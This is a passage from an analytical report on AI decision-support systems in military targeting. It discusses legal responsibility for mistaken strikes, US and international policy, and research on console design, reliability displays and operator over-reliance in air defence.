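Dorsey is also concerned about proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people a bomb will kill, and some armed forces set a numerical cutoff for civilian deaths. Dorsey warns that such figures can replace the judgment the rule requires. A precise estimate can also make a bad target nomination seem more credible. If the software estimates that a strike on a house identified as an important command post will kill two civilians, the attack may look proportionate. But if the house is not a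 command post, there is no military advantage to weigh against those deaths, and even a perfect casualty estimate would not reveal the mistake.

One counterargument is that good decision aids can help commanders obey the law. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), published by the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, records the argument that faster and wider analysis of the available information might make compliance easier and reduce the risk to civilians. Dorsey herself accepts that these tools can sometimes prevent violations. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that precision is not the same as distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians, but says precision obviously helps anyone trying to tell them apart. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* responds that such claims fit poorly with reports from Gaza.

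Neither side has the data it needs to compare civilian harm in similar operations with and without the software. Dorsey and Bo's case study depends on disputed reporting, and proponents mostly describe what the tools could do. The comparison would have to include the number of strikes as well as the error rate. If analysts working by hand produce 100 targets and 20% are wrong, they cause 20 wrongful strikes. If software halves the error rate but triples the number of targets, it causes 30. A commander could then truthfully say that strikes had become more accurate, even though more civilians had died.

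### Operator, commander, developer, state

If the strike on the house kills a family, at least four parties might have to answer for it. *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which software mistakes a hospital for a command centre. It raises the question of whether to hold responsible the commander who accepted the recommendation, the analyst who could not see the data behind it, or the programmer who wrote the code years before.

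The operator or analyst is the easiest person to identify. She commits a war crime if she intentionally helps to attack civilians, and national law may cover more conduct. American military law, for example, also punishes negligent dereliction of duty. But a negligence case would have to show what a careful person in her position would have done differently, which may be nothing if she had only one label from the machine and a minute to decide.

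The commander has his own duties when he decides on attacks. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, he can also be liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known of them and failed to act. The doctrine is of limited use here because it normally requires a crime by a subordinate. Software isn't a subordinate, and if the analyst honestly believed the nomination, she may have committed no crime.

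Developers are further from the strike, and American courts protect them. Relatives of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that in wartime neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom the armed forces direct force. The ruling might not protect a developer who knowingly concealed a fault.

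The state can still be answerable under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation if they violate the treaty. A claimant generally need not prove that any individual had a guilty mind. But it is hard to find a court with jurisdiction over the state, so payment often depends on diplomacy.

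When a state relies on bad data and hits something it did not intend to hit, it may pay compensation without anyone standing trial. This happened after NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Wolf cites as a case of misidentification. American intelligence had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the attack killed three Chinese journalists. The committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor did not think the aircrew should bear responsibility for having received the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to pursue senior leaders, because another agency had given them false information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others. The United States later paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

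### Why intent is hard to prove

The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. A commander who believes that a house is a command post does not intend to attack civilians, even if his belief is careless. Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts excludes liability if it removes the required intent or knowledge. The more a commander trusted the recommendation, the stronger this defence is, so automation bias could help to acquit him.

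The Yugoslavia tribunal used a looser standard in the Galić judgment, holding that recklessness could suffice if the attacker knew of the risk to civilians and took it anyway. Under that standard, a prosecutor could rely on a history of false nominations, warnings in training, or a supporting file that the commander never opened. The International Criminal Court's general rule is stricter. It requires the accused to mean to cause a consequence or to be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

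Responsibility is harder to assign when an officer approves many nominations. If he approves 1,000 and knows that about 10% are wrong, he can be practically certain that he is approving attacks on many civilian homes. A prosecutor could argue that he was aware this would happen in the ordinary course of events. The officer would answer that the crime concerns where he directed each attack, and that he thought each house was 90% likely to be a military target. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger if the officer could easily have found the wrong entries, but courts have not yet settled the question.

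### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. We usually hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour because they control it and can predict what it will do. Matthias argued that if a machine changes its own rules through experience, neither its maker nor its operator has enough control to deserve the blame, and the machine can't be blamed either.

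Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits an atrocity, the programmer may have warned that it could act unpredictably, the commander did not choose its target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow believes fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

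Decision support does not fit this argument exactly, because a person chooses the target. She has control in the narrow sense that nothing happens unless she acts, but she may not know whether the main premise of her decision is true. People excuse ignorance only if it was not the person's own fault, so the responsibility gap for fallback evidence depends on why the other evidence was missing. An operator whose link is down has a better excuse than one who didn't open the flight schedule.

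Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. In a 2019 paper, she used the term "moral crumple zone" for the human closest to a failed automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what went wrong. An article in Small Wars Journal similarly criticises placing the whole legal burden on a final operator who lacks the time or information to contest a recommendation.

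The cases in this field only partly support Elish. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 accident, but the captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his period in command. Armed forces sometimes avoid blaming either the machine or the nearest human, so no one is held responsible.

Other writers deny that the technology creates a responsibility gap. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from an American defence institute, argues that any gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. It says the real danger is that commanders use computer outputs and confidence scores as "moral insulation" from what they do. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, also place the main failure outside the technology, arguing that incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability undermine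 formal human oversight.

This criticism fits the Tornado shootdown well, since earlier choices by people outside the crew did much to cause it. Each of those people made only a small contribution, which may not be enough to justify punishing anyone. Institutions can still investigate, admit fault, compensate the victims and change the system. If responsibility includes those duties as well as punishment, the responsibility gap is much smaller than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. But a family that wants a particular person put on trial may still find nobody to accuse.

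### When deferring is the right decision

Blame also presupposes wrongdoing, and following the machine may have been right. Wood and colleagues cite Fritz (2024) as a general defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions. The basic case for deference resembles the case for taking a doctor's advice. If the commander guesses correctly about buildings 70% of the time and the software is right 90% of the time on the same kind of building, he will make 30 mistakes in 100 by trusting his own guesses and 10 by accepting the software's, so overruling it to exercise human judgment would kill more people by mistake.

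Soldiers already defer to other people's judgment. An artillery crew fires at coordinates from an observer miles away and never sees the target. But the crew can ask the observer what he saw, and a court can question him afterwards, whereas a model may offer no explanation or an unreliable one. This difference is a good reason to demand records and tests from whoever supplies the software, but it doesn't show that the commander would do better by trusting his own judgment.

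The case for deferring to software is strongest on plain questions of fact, and it requires evidence that the software works in the conditions at hand. The case is weaker on whether civilian deaths would be excessive, because a record of identifying buildings correctly does not show that software can judge that. The two kinds of question also sometimes overlap. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that identifies threats by how people walk. It may label a disabled civilian a "threat" if that person's gait is missing from the training data. A commander who accepts the label as fact also accepts someone else's assumptions about what a civilian looks like.

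### Which policies cover advice?

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement, according to the Australian Army's professional-education site The Cove, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action.

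The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that identify potential targets and cue an operator to them. A "hostile" label inside a missile system can therefore fall under the directive, while the same label on an intelligence analyst's screen does not, even though either may be the only evidence its user has.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive to decision support and make a specific person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target. This would stop everyone from blaming someone else. But the rule could create Elish's crumple zone unless the named person has the time to examine the target and the authority to delay the strike.

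The January 2023 version of the directive apparently remained in force in early December 2026, but Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It acknowledges a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. *Bloomberg*, Mail.ru's summary of the same report, adds that the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

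In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was working to set up an autonomous warfare command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The command would change who runs these programmes, but it would not by itself determine who answers for a bad recommendation. Britain's policy, JSP 936 of November 2024, covers military AI more broadly than the American directive and, as The Cove reports, requires "appropriate human oversight".

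The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The State Department described it as covering decision support as well as weapons. The declaration is not legally binding, but it commits states to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch still listed it among states' commitments, but criticised such initiatives for abstract language about "responsibility" that could obscure existing legal duties.

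That criticism came in a briefing for talks in Geneva the same month, which the UN General Assembly had called for in Resolution 80/58. The talks covered military AI in general, including decision support, but they were informal, and as of December 2026 no treaty deals specifically with decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options: add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or give it no special treatment. They consider all three defensible and expect the choice to depend on political will.

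Human Rights Watch went much further and asked for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. This would forbid the strike on the house, which seems right if the commander can wait for morning. It might also forbid the air-defence operator from acting on a flag when a real attacker is a minute away, and she would then have to decide with less evidence than she has now.

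## How can a system be designed for use when information is scarce?

If an air-defence operator may fire on little more than a machine's flag, console designers can at least help her judge that flag. They can change what the screen shows and when, and they can require a second source before she fires. Nearly all of these measures take time or let some attackers through. Researchers have tested several of them, but seldom with users who had so little other evidence.

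### Showing data or recommending an answer

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) tested an imperfect aid for identifying aircraft. It gave some participants information about each aircraft's status and gave others a recommended identification. Both kinds of help were useful when correct, but wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information, which left participants to draw the conclusion themselves.

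*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises two later experiments with similar results. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) simulated a command post where participants chose which friendly units should attack which targets. An aid either organised the information or also recommended choices. Participants did better with correct advice of any kind than they did working by hand. Wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than working by hand, especially when the aid named a single best option. When the aid was right 80% of the time, errors in its recommendations did more harm than errors in the organised information. When it was right only 60% of the time, errors in either reduced accuracy.

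In the other experiment, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. One version identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. Both versions improved pilots' decisions when accurate and worsened them when inaccurate, but the version with recommendations did more harm. Pilots followed its advice even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

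A designer must therefore weigh frequent small gains against rarer large losses. Suppose that, compared with a data display, a recommendation produces 5 more correct decisions per 100 when it is right and 30 fewer when it is wrong. Recommending is better only if the software is right more than 86% of the time. In the earlier air-defence example, the software was right about 90% of the time on clear tracks, where recommending would gain 1.5 correct decisions per 100. It was right about 70% of the time under jamming, where recommending would lose 5.5. With these figures, the console should recommend in clear conditions and show data when it detects jamming.

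However, displaying data helps only if the operator can interpret it. If her radar picture is cluttered and the software has detected a faint radio emission that she cannot interpret, hiding the software's conclusion would leave her with almost no evidence.

Withholding only the recommended action may also not be enough. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. One aid diagnosed faults, a second also recommended repairs, and a third carried them out once the student agreed. Students relied uncritically on all three aids to a similar degree. Even the simplest aid gave a diagnosis, as a military system does when it labels a contact "hostile".

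### Listing what is missing

After USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display the programme developed for a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons. Tests with experienced officers had shown problems with existing consoles. Officers mixed up track numbers, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first assessment after new information had contradicted it.

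Several parts of the new display reduced how much the officers had to remember. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was gaining or losing altitude, and a side view replayed its path. Each alert showed how long ago it had occurred, so officers didn't have to work this out from a clock time.

The part most relevant to fallback evidence was a panel called "basis for assessment", which listed the evidence for and against the software's assessment of a track, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. For example, an officer who treats an aircraft as a threat may be assuming that it carries a weapon. Once he sees this assumption listed, he can send a friendly aircraft to look. The panel also let officers check how well the same data fitted another assessment.

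Eight expert teams tried a prototype in a simulator. Each did two scenarios with existing consoles and two with the prototype added. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many ambiguous contacts appeared in a short time. Five other experts had decided which contacts were critical. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not towards the end. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and needed to pass less sensor data to each other by voice. They issued about as many warnings as before.

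These are good results for a busy crew, but they don't show that listing missing evidence prevents mistaken engagements. The researchers tested all the panels together, so they could not measure what each one contributed. They write that the evidence panel makes a crew less likely to engage friendly or neutral aircraft by mistake, but they base this on officers' ratings, not a count of such engagements.

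The officers also spent more of their time on other panels, which showed a track's current data, its history and the actions due. This fits an earlier analysis of how officers assess a situation. In 87% of the exchanges of information, they matched events to something familiar. In only 12%, they built an explanation for events that fitted no pattern, which is the task the evidence panel is designed for. Officers said the panel helped substantially when the data were ambiguous and they had time. The air-defence operator has ambiguous data but only a minute, so her list would have to be very short.

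Morrison and colleagues dropped another panel, which used coloured squares to show how closely a track matched known threats, because officers didn't like it or use it as intended. Dropping it may have done little harm, since a close match can be misleading. For example, a descending Tornado aircraft matched the Patriot system's criteria for a missile.

### Displaying reliability and age

Participants in Wang and colleagues' combat task relied on an "unknown" reply more appropriately if they knew how reliable it was. But a reliability figure learned in training is wrong once jamming starts. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) therefore tested displays that showed a running estimate of an identification aid's reliability. Participants could use the estimate, but how well depended on the display's layout.

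The reliability estimate on the console should come from tests in similar conditions, because a model's own confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls. The console should show the share of flags that are correct, for example "about 10 in 100 aircraft flagged under jamming are hostile", instead of the software's overall accuracy. To display this share, somebody has to keep the base rate up to date. If nobody has tested the software in the present conditions, the console should show "reliability unknown".

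The system should also show the age of its inputs. If the target file for the school in Minab had shown when somebody last confirmed the building's use, planners would have had a reason to check it again. The date has to be that of the observation, because if the system shows when staff last copied or edited the record, old information will look recent after every transfer to a new database.

The screen should also mark which inputs the software has already used. Such a mark might have warned the Patriot crew not to count the missing friend-or-foe reply twice.

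Labels that flag old information can produce too many warnings. If half the entries in a database are more than two years old and each shows a red mark, analysts will soon ignore the marks. Designers could set the age limit for each kind of information by how quickly it changes, perhaps a day for a map of air corridors and several years for the position of a bridge.

### When should the system give no answer?

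Dual-task experiments, in which people use an aid while doing something else, suggest that a weak recommendation can be worse than none. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. This supports having the system output "insufficient data", although abstaining can also do harm.

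In the earlier jamming example, the software flagged 315 of 1,000 aircraft, of which only 30 were hostile. Suppose wrongly holding fire is four times as harmful as wrongly firing. The operator should then fire only if an aircraft is more than 20% likely to be hostile. If she still believes a flagged aircraft is 32% likely to be hostile, as it would be in clear conditions, she will fire on all 315 and hit 285 harmless aircraft. An "insufficient data" message would prevent this.

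If wrongly holding fire is instead 15 times as harmful as wrongly firing, the threshold for firing falls to about 6%. A flagged aircraft exceeds that threshold because it has roughly a 10% chance of being an attacker. If the software withholds its flags, the operator has only the 5% base rate and should hold fire, so 30 attackers that she could have stopped get through. Withholding flags prevents her from overestimating them, but it also removes evidence she may need.

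It is usually better to keep the flag and show that it now means a 10% chance that the aircraft is hostile. The software should abstain when its inputs are so poor that flags are about as common among harmless aircraft as among hostile ones, or when nobody knows those rates. It should also name the missing input. An operator who sees "transponder query jammed" instead of just "insufficient data" might know to try the radio.

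### Judging before the machine answers

A console could withhold its label until the operator has entered her own view. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, summarises experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice. These methods slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly by helping people reject wrong advice, but they did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least. Participants in the drone exercise also answered first and still often deferred to the robot, so answering first seems to offer little protection to people who have little information to base an answer on.

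The information people see before they judge may matter more. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two experiments with 90 people each. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, saw a computer's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Before their first decision, some saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the angle of entry. Everyone followed the same order of work, so the experiments tested the value of this background information, not the order.

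In the second experiment, the computer was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. Participants who had seen the background information followed significantly fewer of its wrong recommendations, but still followed roughly 40% of them. They also reported more effort and mental demand. They had no time limit. The information included the weather in which the computer failed, which probably helped them notice when to distrust it. An indicator that jamming has started could help an air-defence operator in the same way.

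Miller would go further and often drop the recommendation. In his "hypothesis-driven" approach, the user proposes an answer and the system presents evidence for and against it. An operator might select "airliner" and see that the speed fits but the aircraft is outside its corridor. She could then select "fighter" and compare the evidence. She would have no recommended label to copy, but would still benefit from signals that only the software can interpret.

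Miller's paper argues for the approach but reports no trial of it. He asked an audience whether they would prefer a friend who gives answers or one who questions their ideas, and only three of more than 100 people chose the first. That preference doesn't show that people decide better with the approach. Miller intends it for infrequent decisions where the user has time to explore, so it would suit a commander who has until morning to decide about a house better than an operator with one minute.

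### Supporting a decision before it is urgent

A system can also help before anyone knows a decision will be needed. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Recommendations* with 32 airline pilots, who had to choose where to land in a simulated in-flight emergency. One version of the software recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. Another marked possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, so that pilots could prepare a plan, but recommended nothing. A third combined the two, and a fourth only displayed data once the emergency began.

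In the last scenario, Hamburg airport closed. The versions with recommendations ranked Hanover first, but the software did not account for the many other diverted aircraft that would be heading there.

| Version of the software | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

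Only the difference between recommendations and data alone was statistically significant. That difference is decent evidence that a recommendation can keep even professionals from considering what the software leaves out. The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker. With eight pilots in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 6 versus 4 about 30% of the time.

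Continuous support also influenced pilots by marking slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, a good alternative. Several pilots thought the runways were fine but found the red hard to ignore.

The combined version had the clearest advantage in speed. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three kinds of AI support decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster than those with data alone. In a medical emergency, recommendations alone saved no time, apparently because pilots had to check them. Pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of these pilots had already picked an airport, and the recommendation confirmed their choice.

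A few pilots explicitly treated the software's recommendation as a fallback. They looked at their own options first and took the recommendation only when none of them was satisfactory. Zhang, Feger and colleagues observed this three times, all in the Hamburg scenario, where the software's first choice was poor.

For air defence, continuous support could mean showing which airliners are due, which friendly aircraft have faulty transponders, and which sensors are out of service. In quiet periods, the operator would then gather evidence that she has no time to collect later. This is probably the most useful measure for fallback situations because it makes them rarer. However, it takes up her attention on shifts when nothing happens, and it helps less with an unexpected kind of emergency. For example, the pilots had mostly prepared to land quickly, so their plans were of little use when Hamburg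 closed and they had plenty of time.

### Requiring two different kinds of sensor

American missile-warning officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars later detect the missile in flight. Sunlight on clouds might cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but it will not produce a radar echo. In November 1979, warning computers falsely showed a large Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

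As an example of the rule in air defence, suppose that 500 of 10,000 aircraft are hostile. An infrared camera and the radar-based software each flag 90% of the hostile aircraft and 10% of the others, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Hostile aircraft missed | Harmless aircraft flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 50 | 950 | 32% |
| The software and the camera must agree | 95 | 95 | 81% |

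Requiring the software and the camera to agree spares 855 harmless aircraft but lets 45 more attackers through. It is the better rule unless wrongly holding fire is more than 19 times as harmful as wrongly firing. Most of the benefit depends on the errors being unrelated. If the camera also flagged half of the harmless aircraft that the software flags, both would flag 475 harmless aircraft, and only 46% of the aircraft flagged by both would be attackers.

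The rule also causes a delay, because the radars need some minutes to confirm a launch. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, but defenders may have only those few minutes to respond to a short-range missile.

When only one source flags an aircraft, the display must show whether the second source was working and detected nothing or was unable to observe. If the software flags an aircraft and a working camera does not, the probability that the aircraft is hostile falls from 32% to 5%. If fog blocks the camera's view, the probability stays at 32%. A display that reads "not confirmed" in both cases hides this difference.

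When the second sensor is out, a sensible policy is to look for a substitute of a different kind, such as a human observer or a radio call, and meanwhile to take steps that the crew can reverse. They can warn the aircraft, send people to shelters or prepare a launcher, provided that preparing it cannot set off an automatic shot, as it did in the F-18 accident. If the commander forbade firing whenever the second sensor was out, an enemy could disable the defence by blinding one camera. If he waived the rule automatically, blinding the camera would bring back all 950 false flags. He should therefore decide beforehand when a threat is serious enough to fire on one sensor, since the operator will have no time to work it out.

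### Training for the conditions that cause trouble

Crews need practice with a system that has lost some of its inputs. Manzey and colleagues cite experiments by Bahner and others in which an aid misdiagnosed a fault in a life-support system. The wrong diagnosis was accepted by 21% of participants in one study and 75% in another. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to accept its answers without checking them properly.

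A crew could practise with the radio off, then with jamming, then with yesterday's map, and be told after each track what the aircraft was. This would give them feedback that operations seldom provide. It may also work better than telling them to check the machine's recommendations, which made little difference in Skitka's simulator.

Trainers can stage too many failures. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes. If half the labels in an exercise are wrong, crews may learn to distrust a system that is usually right. Trainers who stage extra failures to save time should tell crews the real failure rate and include some sessions that match it.

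### Keeping a log of what the user could see

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve logs and readable records of how a model reached its recommendation. An investigator also needs to know what was on the user's screen. A useful log would record the display every few seconds, the age of each input, which sources were unavailable and why, and which sources the user opened. The investigator could then tell whether a user who didn't look at the flight schedule had time to do so.

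The log takes none of the operator's time, but it must be secure, because an enemy who captured it would learn when the system lacks information. Crews may also worry that it will be used to blame them. Its greatest benefit would probably come later, if analysts can establish what each aircraft really was. They could then calculate how often flags were right under jamming and use that figure instead of an expert's guess.

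### Testing people and system together

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose standards for buying these systems and stress tests on simulated "military ranges". To make these tests cover fallback use, the buyer could have operators judge the same kinds of recorded track with and without the software's label, first with every input working and then with the radio, the transponder query or the clean radar picture removed. The buyer should set the pass mark for each condition before the test.

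Here too, the buyer needs separate results for each condition. Suppose the label prevents 20 mistakes on 900 clear tracks but causes 15 on 100 jammed ones. Over all 1,000 tracks, operators make 5 fewer mistakes with the label, so the system appears to pass. The buyer could accept the system on condition that it displays its label differently under jamming, and then test that change too.

Testing one condition with one version of the display takes about 33 hours of operator time if each of 20 operators spends a minute per track on 100 tracks. The buyer should therefore start with the inputs that crews are most likely to be missing.

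### One screen for the unidentified aircraft

Suppose the operator's radio is broken, an enemy is jamming the sector, and an aircraft will be close enough to attack in 60 seconds. Her old screen shows the word "hostile". A redesigned screen might show this instead:

| Part of the screen | What she sees |
|---|---|
| Track | Descending; path over the last five minutes; radar data 3 seconds old |
| Evidence for "hostile" | Flying towards the base; outside civil corridors, according to yesterday's map |
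| Evidence against | Speed typical of a business jet |
| Unknown | Transponder query jammed; radio out of order; no second sensor in this area |
| Assumption | Nobody has rerouted civil flights since yesterday |
| Software's label | "Hostile", weak evidence: about 10 in 100 aircraft flagged under jamming are hostile |
| Quickest check | Today's civil flight schedule: 15 seconds |

The label appears after the user enters a provisional view or after 10 seconds, whichever comes first. If less than 30 seconds remain, it appears immediately.

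Suppose wrongly holding fire is five times as harmful as wrongly firing, so she should fire only if the aircraft is more than 17% likely to be hostile. With the old screen, she might remember the 32% figure from training and fire immediately. The new screen shows her that the probability is only 10% and she still has time for one check.

Suppose 80% of harmless aircraft match a flight on the schedule, and 5% of hostile ones do too. If the operator finds a match for a flagged aircraft, the probability that it is hostile falls below 1%. If she finds none, the probability rises to 33% and she should fire. Under jamming, the software flags 285 harmless aircraft and 30 hostile ones in every 1,000. She would now fire on 57 of those harmless aircraft instead of all 285, and would miss one or two more of the hostile ones.

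The real improvement would probably be smaller. The software may be especially likely to flag private jets and rerouted airliners, which are also the harmless aircraft most likely to be missing from the schedule. The screen also takes time to read, and nobody has tested this combination of features.

With only 15 seconds left, she could not read the lists and complete the check. The screen should then show only the direction of flight, the figure of 10 in 100, and the 17% threshold her commander set before the shift. Because 10 in 100 is below that threshold, she should hold fire.
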